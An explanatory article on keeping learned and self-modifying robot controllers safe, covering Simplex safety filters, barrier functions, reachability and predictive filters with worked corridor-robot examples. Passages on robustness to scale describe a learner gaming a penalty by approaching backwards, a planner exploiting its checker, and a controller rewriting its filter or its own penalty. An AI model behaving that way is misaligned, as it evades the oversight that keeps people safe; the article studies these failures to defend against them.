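# Keeping robot controllers safe and useful as they learn, change themselves and become more capable

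## What must a robot controller do to stay safe as it becomes more capable?

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into motion. Many times a second, it reads cameras, joint sensors or laser scanners and sends a command, such as a torque for a motor, a speed for a wheel or a position for a gripper. Older controllers are often short enough for an engineer to read and analyse by hand. Many newer ones are neural networks that learn from recorded demonstrations or the robot's own trials, and nobody can read them in the same way. Researchers in safe control study how such a program can improve, and even alter itself, without the robot hurting anyone, breaking things or abandoning its task.

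The vocabulary comes from control theory, and one example illustrates most of it. A wheeled robot rolls down a corridor at 1 metre per second towards a person who is standing still. Its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²). The *state* is the list of numbers needed to predict what happens next; here the distance d to the person and the speed v are enough. The *command* is what the controller may choose, here an acceleration u between full braking and full throttle. A *dynamics model* describes how the state responds to each command. In this example, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, gives the general form as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)). The next state depends on the present state x, the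 command u and a disturbance w, which stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a patch of wet floor. The *task controller*, or policy, is a rule π that chooses u based on x to get a job done.

Checking a robot's present state against a list of limits is not enough to keep it safe. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every limit now but leave no way to avoid a violation later. For example, a robot that brakes at the rate a from the speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 0.25 m at 1 m/s with 2 m/s² of braking. If the robot is moving at that speed towards a person 20 cm away, it has touched nobody and so has broken no limit, but no command can prevent the collision. Even with full braking, it reaches the person at about 0.45 m/s.

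One has to check that the robot is in the *safe set*, the states from which it can still avoid every harm on a stated list. If contact is the only harm on the list, the safe set contains every pair of distance d and speed v for which the margin, d − v²/(2a), is zero or more. Under full braking, at deceleration a, the distance and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so the margin stays constant until the robot stops. A robot that starts in the safe set can therefore always stay in it by braking fully.

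Control theorists call this property *invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is *forward invariant* when one particular controller keeps the system in it. It is *control invariant* when every state in the set offers at least one permitted command that keeps the system there. Control invariance depends on the robot, its brakes and the corridor, so it holds whichever controller is driving.

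*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that many robots can reach a known control invariant set simply by braking. A fixed-wing drone or a humanoid in mid-stride cannot, so someone has to work out a harder manoeuvre for it. For the robot in the corridor, the stopping distance of 0.25 m holds only within an *operating envelope*, the loads, speeds, surfaces and sensing errors under which the safety claim has been shown to hold. If a spill halves the braking, the robot needs 0.5 m. If the person starts walking towards it, the safe distance must be recalculated. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, so a better controller that completes its rounds at 2 m/s needs 1 m on the same dry floor, four times the original distance.

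### Safe, appropriate and still useful

People who ask for a safe robot usually want three things. The robot should be *safe*, meaning that no harm on a given list occurs; *appropriate* for the people and the setting; and *without loss of function*, meaning that it still does its job.

The mathematics of robot safety covers only a narrow, physical sense of the word. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its surroundings, and credits that compact definition with decades of progress. A corridor robot that always brakes at the last permissible moment and stops a centimetre from somebody's shins hits no one, but few people would tolerate it. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot can feel unsafe without ever causing a hazard, for instance because the people near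 it cannot predict how it will respond. They also separate what a robot could do from what it should do. A robot that picks up a bag of chips with a crushing grip has completed the task as stated, but it should have gripped the bag more gently. Other limits depend on what things are and mean, which a distance sensor cannot detect. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them.

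In Schoellig and colleagues' formulation, the designer looks for the controller that minimises a cost J, which encodes the job, subject to constraints g(x, u) ≤ 0, which encode the limits. Without the cost, a robot that never moves would solve the problem. Its stopping distance is zero, so its margin equals its distance from the person and can never be negative. It therefore stays in the safe set, whatever its brakes or the floor. But if the robot was meant to carry medicine to the person in the corridor, the patient misses a dose, and the safety proof still holds because the constraints don't cover missed doses. A safety claim is worth very little without a figure for how much of its job the robot does.

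Learned controllers still face a trade-off between safety and task performance. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) deals with diffusion policies, which produce a motion by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Adding a safety layer to such a policy can distort its motions enough to markedly reduce task performance. The paper describes providing real-time protection in changing surroundings without reducing task success as an open problem.

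### A guarantee for controllers that nobody has tested

Designers usually gain confidence in a controller by testing it, for example by running the corridor robot a thousand times and counting the contacts. The count is good evidence about that controller in that corridor, but about very little else. When the designers install a better-trained version, they have to start the count again.

Safety "at any level of intelligence" means that the robot stays in the safe set for every controller π. A test supports this claim for only one π, from the starting states that the testers tried. The claim cannot hold for every π if π commands the motors directly, since one possible π is "accelerate at the person". Another component must therefore stand between the task controller and the motors, and the proof must rest on that component, the brakes and the dynamics model, without assuming that π chooses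 sensible commands. Control invariance makes this possible because it guarantees that an acceptable command always exists. The standard component of this kind is a *safety filter*, which checks each command and replaces any that would lead out of the safe set. Schoellig and colleagues describe such filters as independent of the control policy.

A guarantee of this kind does not weaken as π becomes more capable, provided that π can affect the world only through commands the filter checks, and only in ways the model covers. This condition matters more as capability grows. A controller that can also talk to the person, push a trolley in front of the scanner or rewrite the filter has options that the calculation does not include.

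In *Robustness to Scale*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018) generalised the demand. He argued that the design of an AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capability changes, and he described three such changes. When a system *scales up*, restrictions can fail if they worked only because the system had not yet found a way round them. Suppose the corridor robot loses points whenever its front scanner registers a person within half a metre. A weak learner keeps its distance, but a stronger one may discover that it can avoid the penalty by approaching backwards. When a system *scales down*, part of it turns out weaker than the design assumed. For example, a robot may plan to slip past somebody because it wrongly predicts that they will step aside. *Relative scale* concerns parts that become more capable at different rates. If one part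 suggests plans and another checks them for faults, a stronger suggester can end up with plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

People disagree about how much each of these matters. One reader of *Robustness to Scale* replied that scaling down is no great concern if tests can show that a component sits well above the level at which the whole system would fail. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), an essay from an AI safety company, describes a change of mind towards taking scaling down more seriously. The essay's position looks stronger for robots, since dirty lenses and worn brake pads routinely reduce what a robot can do. Another reply warned that properties which look independent of scale usually hold over only a few orders of magnitude. Garrabrant allowed for this, writing that people may have to depend on systems that are not very robust and take care not to push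 them too far. Engineers do something similar when they specify an operating envelope.

### Learning, and changing how to learn

In all of these cases, a designer replaces one controller with a better one, but a robot's own software can do that too. *Self-modification* is a lasting change that a robot's own software makes to its controller, its models or its way of learning, and it comes in degrees. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these degrees with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp.

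A fixed controller may adjust within an attempt, but it keeps nothing afterwards, so it goes on missing. A robot that learns under a fixed recipe keeps what it learns. For example, an expert's correction changes its policy, or new contact data repair a dynamics model that had mistaken a light touch for a firm hold. But people chose the recipe, which covers which attempts to collect, how to score them and how to turn the scores into an update. A robot that changes the recipe might find that its scoring program has been counting slipping grasps as successes, rewrite the program and train again. In the terms of Luo and colleagues, tuning the grasp under a fixed penalty for slipping only improves behaviour, however many times it is repeated, while revising the penalty changes the learning procedure. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction.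 It counts a robot that keeps refitting its success detector by a fixed rule as still running the old recipe, even though the detector's judgments shift during training.

How long safety evidence stays valid for the corridor robot depends on whether its controller is fixed, learns from experience, or can change how it learns. Tests of a fixed braking point remain valid as long as the floor and brakes don't change. If the robot learns its braking point from experience, old tests no longer describe the current controller, but its designers can still reason about the score it learns from, which might deduct one point for each second of delay and a thousand for a contact. If the robot can also edit its learning procedure, it can change the penalty for contact, so the designers can no longer rely on that score.

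A further step would be a robot that improves its own method of improving, then uses the gain to improve that method again, which the literature calls recursive self-improvement. Two surveys from October 2026 find that nobody has yet shown a robot doing this. Luo and colleagues set two tests. In the first, the component that revises the robot's training recipe responds to failures it has not seen, once with the knowledge it retained from earlier repairs and once without. The recipe it produces with that knowledge must train the better robot. In the second, the component revises itself, again with and without that knowledge, and the informed revision must outperform both the original component and the uninformed revision. They list fifteen robot systems whose papers, names or project materials use the term "recursive self-improvement", and none passes either test. Zhou and colleagues grade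 systems from L0 to L5, and no system in their survey reaches L5. That level requires an independent evaluator to confirm gains across tasks, and each new improvement procedure to outperform the last from the same starting point and on the same budget.

Some studies come fairly close to isolating the benefit of an agent's changes to its own tools or knowledge, but each lacks a control run. PhysEvo lets an AI agent revise both a robot's tools and its own diagnostic tools. Luo and colleagues report that it reached 62.0% on simulated layouts it had not trained on, against 47.2% for the strongest published comparison, and that a real arm succeeded in 84% of 25 trials. The study lacks a run of the same agent with its diagnostic tools frozen. In ENPIRE, coding agents rewrite training code based on real robot trials, but cannot change the services for safety, resets and checking results. The agents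 used a written summary of what they had learned about inserting pins when they moved on to inserting graphics cards, but there was no matched run without the summary.

The two surveys cover much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent checks would be. Nobody has run the comparison, so its result is unknown. Researchers have run a similar comparison in software. Luo and colleagues cite HyperAgents, which designs rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Its median test score was 0.372 when the improving agent could revise itself and 0.213 when the experimenters held that agent fixed, over five runs each. Physical robots lag partly because each recorded revision requires trials and resets and wears the hardware. The surveys' finding describes the field in autumn 2026 and gives no reason to expect that it will stay this way.

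Designers can build safety into three places: around the running controller, in its training and in the rules for changing it. The safety filter checks the running controller's commands, and a *backup controller*, a simple, checked program, takes over when the filter rejects one. In training, designers can penalise harm so that the controller seldom proposes harmful actions, but the usual method limits only average harm, which Zhou and colleagues point out still permits individual violations. An *admission gate* applies the rules for change by deciding whether a proposed modification stays. Zhou and colleagues want the safety requirements and the independent evaluator kept outside the control of the software that proposes modifications. Only protection around the controller comes with a proof that does not depend on the controller's policy, and it covers only harms that someone has specified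 as states. Training can teach manners and sensitivity to context that no one knows how to specify, but it offers no such proof. Sinha and colleagues therefore reject the idea that safety can wait until a capable robot exists.

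## How can a simple safety filter restrain a complex controller?

The classic design for protection around a running controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. They were responding to factories that kept outdated control software because changing it was too risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The line manager refused the change because the technician who had written the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process.

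Sha and his colleagues let the new, complex program run the plant while an old, simple one stood ready to take over. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem of upgrading software safely. If one computer out of three gets a good upgrade, the other two outvote it, and if two get a faulty upgrade, the system fails.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but cannot prove that a fast one does. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and it usually arrives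 sooner than it would from the slow program alone.

A robot's commands are harder to check because there is often no single right answer to compare them with. Sha's solution is to check the state a command would lead to, and allow the command if the simple controller could still cope from there.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the corridor robot is again rolling at 1 m/s with 2 m/s² of braking, and receives a command every tenth of a second. A person stands 40 cm ahead. The *task controller* proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Before the command reaches the motors, a *monitor* uses the dynamics model to predict the state one step later, when the robot would be moving at 1.2 m/s and would be 29 cm from the person. The *backup controller* in this example brakes fully, but it needs 36 cm to stop from 1.2 m/s, so the monitor rejects the command.

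If the task controller had proposed holding the robot's speed, the robot would have been 30 cm from the person with a stopping distance of 25 cm, so the monitor would have allowed the command. One step later, the same proposal would leave only 20 cm, less than the 25 cm needed to stop. The *switching rule* would then give control to the backup, and the robot would stop 5 cm from the person.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a command unrecoverable if it would take the system, within one time step, to a state from which the backup cannot guarantee safety. A monitor can test for this by simulating one step, as above. If the model is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the robot might reach in that step. A cruder method is to shrink the permitted region by the greatest distance the state can move in one step, and switch to the backup as soon as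 the state leaves the smaller region.

The last part of the cycle is the *return of control* to the task controller. In early versions of Simplex, the rejected controller stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. A design that returns control automatically needs a stricter test for the return than for the takeover. Otherwise the task controller could regain control at the boundary, propose the same action and lose control again a tenth of a second later.

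### Why the task controller drops out of the proof

Let R be the set of states from which the backup controller permanently keeps the robot out of harmful states. Phan and colleagues define R as containing no harmful states and being forward invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a robot that starts in R stays in R while the backup controls it.

The safety argument shows by induction that a robot that starts in R stays in R for as long as it runs. At each step, the monitor passes the task controller's command only if the next state would be in R. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the robot follows the backup's command, which leads to a state in R. In both cases, a robot that is in R now will be in R at the next step. The argument doesn't depend on how the task controller picks its commands, so the controller could be a neural network, a program that somebody rewrote overnight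 or a random number generator.

The proof does depend on facts about everything other than the controller. It assumes that the robot starts in R, and a person who steps out of a doorway 20 cm in front of the robot can make that assumption false even if no command was at fault. Designers have to include such people in the model, for instance by making the robot pass doorways slowly.

The dynamics model must also be right. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software faults well but may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change the dynamics that engineers designed the backup for. They propose a version for software and physical failures that occur together.

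A safety filter also depends on its sensors. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) warn about sensors shared by the task software and the safety software. If a shared speed sensor reads too low, the task software may make the robot go faster, and the safety software will not detect the excess speed because it relies on the same wrong reading.

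A safety filter also takes time to react. In Woodman and colleagues' simulated robot, the safety software took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the motors after a person stood in front of the robot. The robot moved at no more than 0.15 m/s, so it could travel only about 3 cm in that time. With the same delay, the corridor robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 22 cm before it began to brake, and would need 47 cm to stop instead of 25 cm.

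A faulty task controller can also cause delays by using up the processor time that the backup needs. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority on the processor.

The backup must work, which is harder to ensure for some robots than others. Finally, Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup. He suggests building the trusted part into a reconfigurable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. The safety of a robot that can alter its own software depends heavily on meeting this requirement.

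Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. They reported that control could only improve. In a version with three computers, even someone with full administrator rights on one computer could not make the control worse. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, so the demonstration illustrates the proof more than it adds statistical evidence. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

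### Layers and safety policies

Roboticists had already separated simple, dependable behaviour from complex behaviour. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) describes a controller built in layers and tested on a detailed simulation. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, and Brooks never altered it once it had been debugged. The next layer makes the robot wander, the one above makes it head for distant places that look reachable, and further layers are meant to build maps and plan. By the time of the 1986 journal version, the system was driving a real robot around laboratories and computer rooms.

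In Brooks's layered design, the lower layers keep running as engineers add higher ones. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the robot still behaves sensibly, though less capably. But higher layers can suppress the outputs of lower ones, so the design protects much less against a higher layer that sends a harmful command than against one that produces no output. A safety filter reverses this priority by letting the simple component override the complex one.

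Woodman and colleagues used this reversed order in what they call safety-driven control. They started from a hazard analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong, and turned the resulting requirements into *safety policies*. These are short rules that either let a motor run normally or restrict it. A robot that picked up and sorted parts needed 22 policies. Five slow the robot, for example when it detects a person. Fourteen stop some or all of its motors, for example when the floor is too wet or the gripper presses too hard. Three abort the task, for example if there is a fire. If two policies apply to the same motor, the stricter one takes effect.

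The researchers tested the system by injecting faults. While the simulated robot stood at a table, 72 seconds into its task, they made the task software request forward motion. The safety software blocked the request, which would have driven the robot into the table. In a separate test, they corrupted a distance sensor's readings and then cut its signal. Each time, the system's confidence in the reading fell below the required level, which triggered the policy that stops forward motion.

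Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that the result at the table was expected, since the policy always activates when the robot detects a table. The experiment shows that the software carries out its rules, but it can't show whether 22 rules are enough. The researchers say that no available hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard for a personal robot. They also chose to stop the robot after any error or unanticipated event, which can keep it from finishing its job.

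### Shielding: rules written in temporal logic

Some limits are easier to state as rules about sequences of events than as distances and speeds. Temporal logic is a formal language for these rules, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed *shielding*, a method that automatically builds a safety component from a temporal logic rule and a description of the system's dynamics. The component corrects any action that would lead to a violation of the rule.

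Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through a thick automatic doorway. It needs two time steps to cross and cannot reverse inside. A warning light comes on two steps before the door starts to close. The rule is:

always (door closing → robot not in doorway)

If the robot moves forward when the light has just come on, it breaks no rule at the next step, because the door is still open. One step later, the door starts to close with the robot halfway through. A monitor that checked only the next state would allow this move, but the shield replaces "forward" with "wait" as soon as the light is on. If the light is off, the robot can enter safely, because even if the light comes on just after it enters, it will be out on the far side by the time the door starts to close.

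To build the shield, a program searches the possible situations in advance and discards those from which the door could force a violation. This search is practical when there are finitely many states and actions, as there are here. Phan and colleagues note that a system with infinitely many states, such as a robot with continuous positions and speeds, first needs a simplified finite description. The guarantee then holds only if that description covers all of the real robot's relevant behavior.

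Like the robot that never moves, a delivery robot whose warning light is stuck on can wait outside forever without breaking the rule.

### Retraining the controller that the filter rejected

A filter that keeps rejecting the same mistake protects people but slows the robot's work. Phan and colleagues therefore added a component to Simplex that retrains the task controller, a neural network, while the backup is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system tests in simulation instead of sending to the motors. The system heavily penalizes commands that would lead to an unrecoverable state and scores the others on how well they do the job.

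The first experiment compared two ways of learning with a filter, using an inverted pendulum. In one, the backup's command replaced each unrecoverable command the network proposed, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own bad proposal, and the backup then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, each network was tested from 1,000 starting positions, and a run ended if the network proposed an unrecoverable command. The networks that had learned from replacements proposed one in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those that had learned from penalties never did, and lasted the full 500 steps. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms, probably because a network trained only on corrected commands has no examples of what it should avoid.

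The main study used a simulated rover, a disc 20 cm across that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s². The backup takes over when the next state would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus 21 cm. The 21 cm consists of a 20 cm safety margin and 1 cm for blind spots between the sensors. At top speed, the total is 41 cm. The backup brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives that way. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 81 cm away, which prevents the rover from switching back and forth between controllers.

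Phan and colleagues ran the full system from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 runs and controlled the system for about 71,000 time steps in total. Each of those steps produced one update to the network. They then tested the network without the filter from 1,000 starting positions, at different stages of retraining.

| Outcome in 1,000 runs without the filter | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
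|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 retraining updates, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover gets into. Timeouts rose before they fell, so for a while the network was getting safer without wasting less time. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so the final figures might be worse in an unfamiliar room.

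The retrained network still output an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so the rover needs its filter. But nobody had to repeat the safety proof after any of the 71,000 changes.

Researchers differ on whether the network should learn from the backup's commands while the backup is driving. Phan and colleagues never train it on those commands. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes doing so as preferable because it takes less computation and requires no simulation. The poor pendulum results don't settle which approach is better for retraining, because they came from networks that learned from scratch. Retraining starts with a network that has already learned the task, and in both papers it reuses the original training data.

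### A human as the task controller

If the proof doesn't depend on the task controller, the task controller can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

The best-known safety filter around a human operator is the F-16 fighter jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began to introduce in 2014. A pilot can black out in a hard turn, or focus on a target and not notice the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. As long as this recovery would clear the ground by a set margin, the system does not interfere. When any further delay would reduce the clearance below that margin,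 the system takes over, carries out the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

This is the corridor robot's switching rule, with a pull-up in place of braking. The calculation needs a model of the aircraft and a map, but no model of the pilot. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. Each case depends on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, but these were real flights, and pilots in danger behave in ways that no designer could list in advance. Intervening late also keeps the system useful, because combat pilots often fly low on purpose and earlier pull-ups would keep interrupting them.

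Airliners use a related idea. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on control laws from the older 747. According to Sha, the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

### When stopping is not safe

Braking works as a backup for the corridor robot because a stationary robot on wheels stays where it is. Sha and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it does no damage when it fails, and they include a separate safety controller for systems that are not fail-safe. An insulin pump is a borderline case because turning it off cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas. Its backup turns the pump off, and the monitor has to trigger the backup before the dose becomes excessive.

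The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its motors to come to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, it comes to a controlled halt but keeps the power on so that it can actively hold its position.

An industrial arm can usually manage all three, because its brakes lock the joints when the power goes. But holding still can be harmful, since an arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table will keep it there. Woodman and colleagues allow for such cases by treating forward and reverse motion as if they came from separate motors, so that a policy can forbid movement towards a hazard while permitting movement away from it.

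A humanoid robot in mid-stride falls if its motors lose power, so a category 0 stop creates a new hazard. The robot can't freeze either, because its body is moving and will tip over its foot, so it has to take a step to stop. A standard simplified model treats the robot as a weight at height h on top of a light leg. If the weight is moving forward at speed v, the foot has to land at what roboticists call the *capture point*, a distance v/√(g/h) ahead of the weight, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The weight then slows down and comes to rest directly above the foot. If the foot lands closer, the robot tips forward over it, and if it lands further away, the robot falls back.

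For a humanoid walking at 1 m/s with its center of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the capture point is about 30 cm ahead. If the leg takes 0.3 seconds to swing into place, the body moves roughly another 30 cm during the swing. The robot needs about 60 cm to stop, compared with 25 cm for the wheeled robot, and it needs a firm, clear patch of floor for its foot. If it is stopping for a person, that person may be standing where the foot needs to land.

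The natural solution is a staged version of the category 1 stop. The robot steps to a standstill, lowers itself into a crouch or kneel, and cuts the power only once it can no longer fall far. Researchers have also trained humanoids to fall with less damage to themselves when a fall is unavoidable, but such a fall may still injure a bystander.

Braking takes one line of code, but a humanoid's backup controller has to sense the robot's balance, choose a foothold and drive several joints at once, and it needs working motors and a working battery to do so. Engineers may find this backup nearly as hard to verify as the walking controller it is meant to replace, but the Simplex proof requires a backup they can trust completely.

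## How does the filter know which states and commands are safe?

A safety filter needs a description of the safe set and a quick way to test a command against it. For the corridor robot, a one-line braking calculation provided both. Robots with many joints, uncertain surroundings or no obvious way to stop need a more general method, and engineers mostly use one of three. Control barrier functions limit how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the whole safe set in advance, assuming that disturbances are always as harmful as possible. Predictive filters search at each step for a plan that ends in a safe stop.

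The running example needs one change. The robot must now keep at least 0.5 m from the person, instead of merely avoiding contact. It still moves at v = 1 m/s and can brake at a = 2 m/s², so its margin at a distance d is

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, now lies 0.75 m from the person.

### Control barrier functions

The switching rule from the previous section does nothing until a command would take the robot out of the safe set, and then it brakes fully. A barrier function intervenes earlier and more gradually.

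The idea goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in the set h ≥ 0 exactly when h never decreases at the set's boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes some later methods that required h never to decrease anywhere in the set. That is far too strict for a robot that has to do useful work, because the corridor robot would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards a person, even one 50 m away.

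The modern condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 2 per second, a robot with a margin of 1 m may reduce it at up to 2 m/s. At a margin of 10 cm the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. The margin can therefore approach zero but can't become negative.

To turn this into a limit on the command, note that d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u. The margin therefore changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

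u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the task controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² while the robot is moving at 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest permitted u | Command sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.25 m | 3.0 m/s² | accelerate at 1.5, as proposed |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.0 m/s² | accelerate at 1.0 |
| 1.25 m | 0.5 m | 0 | hold the speed |
| 0.9 m | 0.15 m | −1.4 m/s² | brake at 1.4 |
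| 0.75 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | brake fully |

A robot with several motors has many permitted commands, so the filter has to choose one. It picks the permitted command nearest to the one the task controller proposed, by solving this problem:

minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here π(x) is the proposed command, L_f h is the rate at which the margin would change with no command, and L_g h is the effect of the command on that rate. In general, α can be any increasing function that is zero at zero. The method assumes that the command enters the dynamics linearly, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on the motors, a formula gives the answer directly.

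Ames and colleagues state a theorem that if h satisfies the condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that picks only permitted commands keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of α. The theorem applies to continuous time, so a filter that acts ten times a second needs a small extra margin.

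The proof works for any positive α, but the choice of α strongly affects how the robot behaves. With α = 10 per second, the robot can hold its speed until it is 0.85 m away, but then has to brake hard.

Finding h is usually the hard part. The obvious choice, d − 0.5, fails because its rate of change is −v, which no command can change instantly, so the filter would have nothing to limit. One remedy is to put the condition on a higher derivative, where the command appears. Ames and colleagues report a simulation of a two-legged robot that walks across stepping stones and falls if it misses one by a few centimetres. Two barrier functions of this kind keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it lands on the stone.

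Another remedy is to simulate an evasive manoeuvre from a given state and set h to the smallest clearance along the way. For the corridor robot, the manoeuvre is full braking and the clearance is d − 0.5. The clearance is smallest when the robot stops, which gives the formula above. This method also works for robots for which h has no simple formula, but the filter also needs the slope of h in every direction, which becomes harder to calculate as the number of state variables grows.

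### Reachability: a game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the safe set without a guess at h or the manoeuvre. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets it up as a game between two players. One chooses the robot's commands u to avoid harm, and the other chooses the disturbance w to cause it. The second player has the advantage of responding instantly to the robot's command. Real disturbances, such as a wet floor, don't react this way, but the assumption ensures that the guarantee covers the worst possible disturbance for any command.

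Let g(x) measure the clearance, so that g(x) ≤ 0 means harm. For the corridor robot, g = d − 0.5. Let V(t, x) be the clearance at time zero if both players start from the state x at an earlier time t and play as well as they can. The calculation starts from V(0, x) = g(x) and works backwards in time through the equation

∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w, of ∇V·f(x, u, w) = 0

where f gives the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the slope of V. This version covers harm only at the final moment. For safety, designers use a variant in which V can't recover once it has fallen, so that a robot that passes through harm and comes out on the other side still counts as unsafe.

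In the solution, states with V > 0 are safe, and the command that achieves the maximum is the best evasive action. The filter can then switch as Simplex does, using this action as the backup.

In the corridor, more speed always reduces V, so the best command is full braking and the long-run solution is again h. The game becomes useful when the designer is unsure about something, such as how much braking the floor allows. If it might allow anything from 1 to 2 m/s², the opponent always picks 1 m/s², and at a speed of 1 m/s the edge of the safe set moves from 0.75 m to 1 m.

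The designer has to choose carefully what the opponent can do. If the person can keep walking towards the robot forever and the robot can't reverse, no state is safe. A rule that applies only while the robot is moving gives a more useful answer. Under that rule, a person walking at 1 m/s adds half a metre to the distance the robot must keep on a dry floor, because the robot takes half a second to stop.

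The main drawback is the amount of computation and memory required. The usual solver stores V on a grid that covers every combination of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, the corridor robot needs 10,000 grid points, and a quadrotor drone with six state variables needs a trillion. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸, which is more than any computer can store.

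Bansal and colleagues describe ways around this. For some systems, a program can split the problem into smaller ones that share variables and still recover the exact answer. They report such calculations for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. In other cases, the program can treat a troublesome variable as an extra disturbance. The resulting safe set is smaller than the true one, but the guarantee still holds. Faster hardware also helps. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors. A robot that could solve the equation on board could, in principle, recompute its safe set when conditions change.

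### Predictive filters: always keep a plan to stop

A predictive filter never computes the whole safe set. At each step, it searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed command and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write this as a search over a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}:

minimise ‖u_task − u₀‖ subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every state and command within its limits and x_N in the terminal safe set

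The terminal safe set is a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the robot safe. The robot carries out only the first command, u₀, and the search then restarts from the new state.

For the corridor robot, the terminal set can be "standing still, at least 0.5 m from the person". Suppose that each command lasts a tenth of a second, the robot is 0.9 m away and the task controller again proposes to accelerate at 1.5 m/s². After one step, the robot would be 0.79 m away and moving at 1.15 m/s. Even if it then braked fully, it would stop 0.46 m from the person, so no acceptable plan starts with this command. The highest first command that leaves an acceptable plan is an acceleration of 0.83 m/s². The barrier function braked at 1.4 m/s² from the same state. Both choices are safe on a dry floor, but the predictive filter leaves almost no margin, and the robot must then brake fully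 a tenth of a second later.

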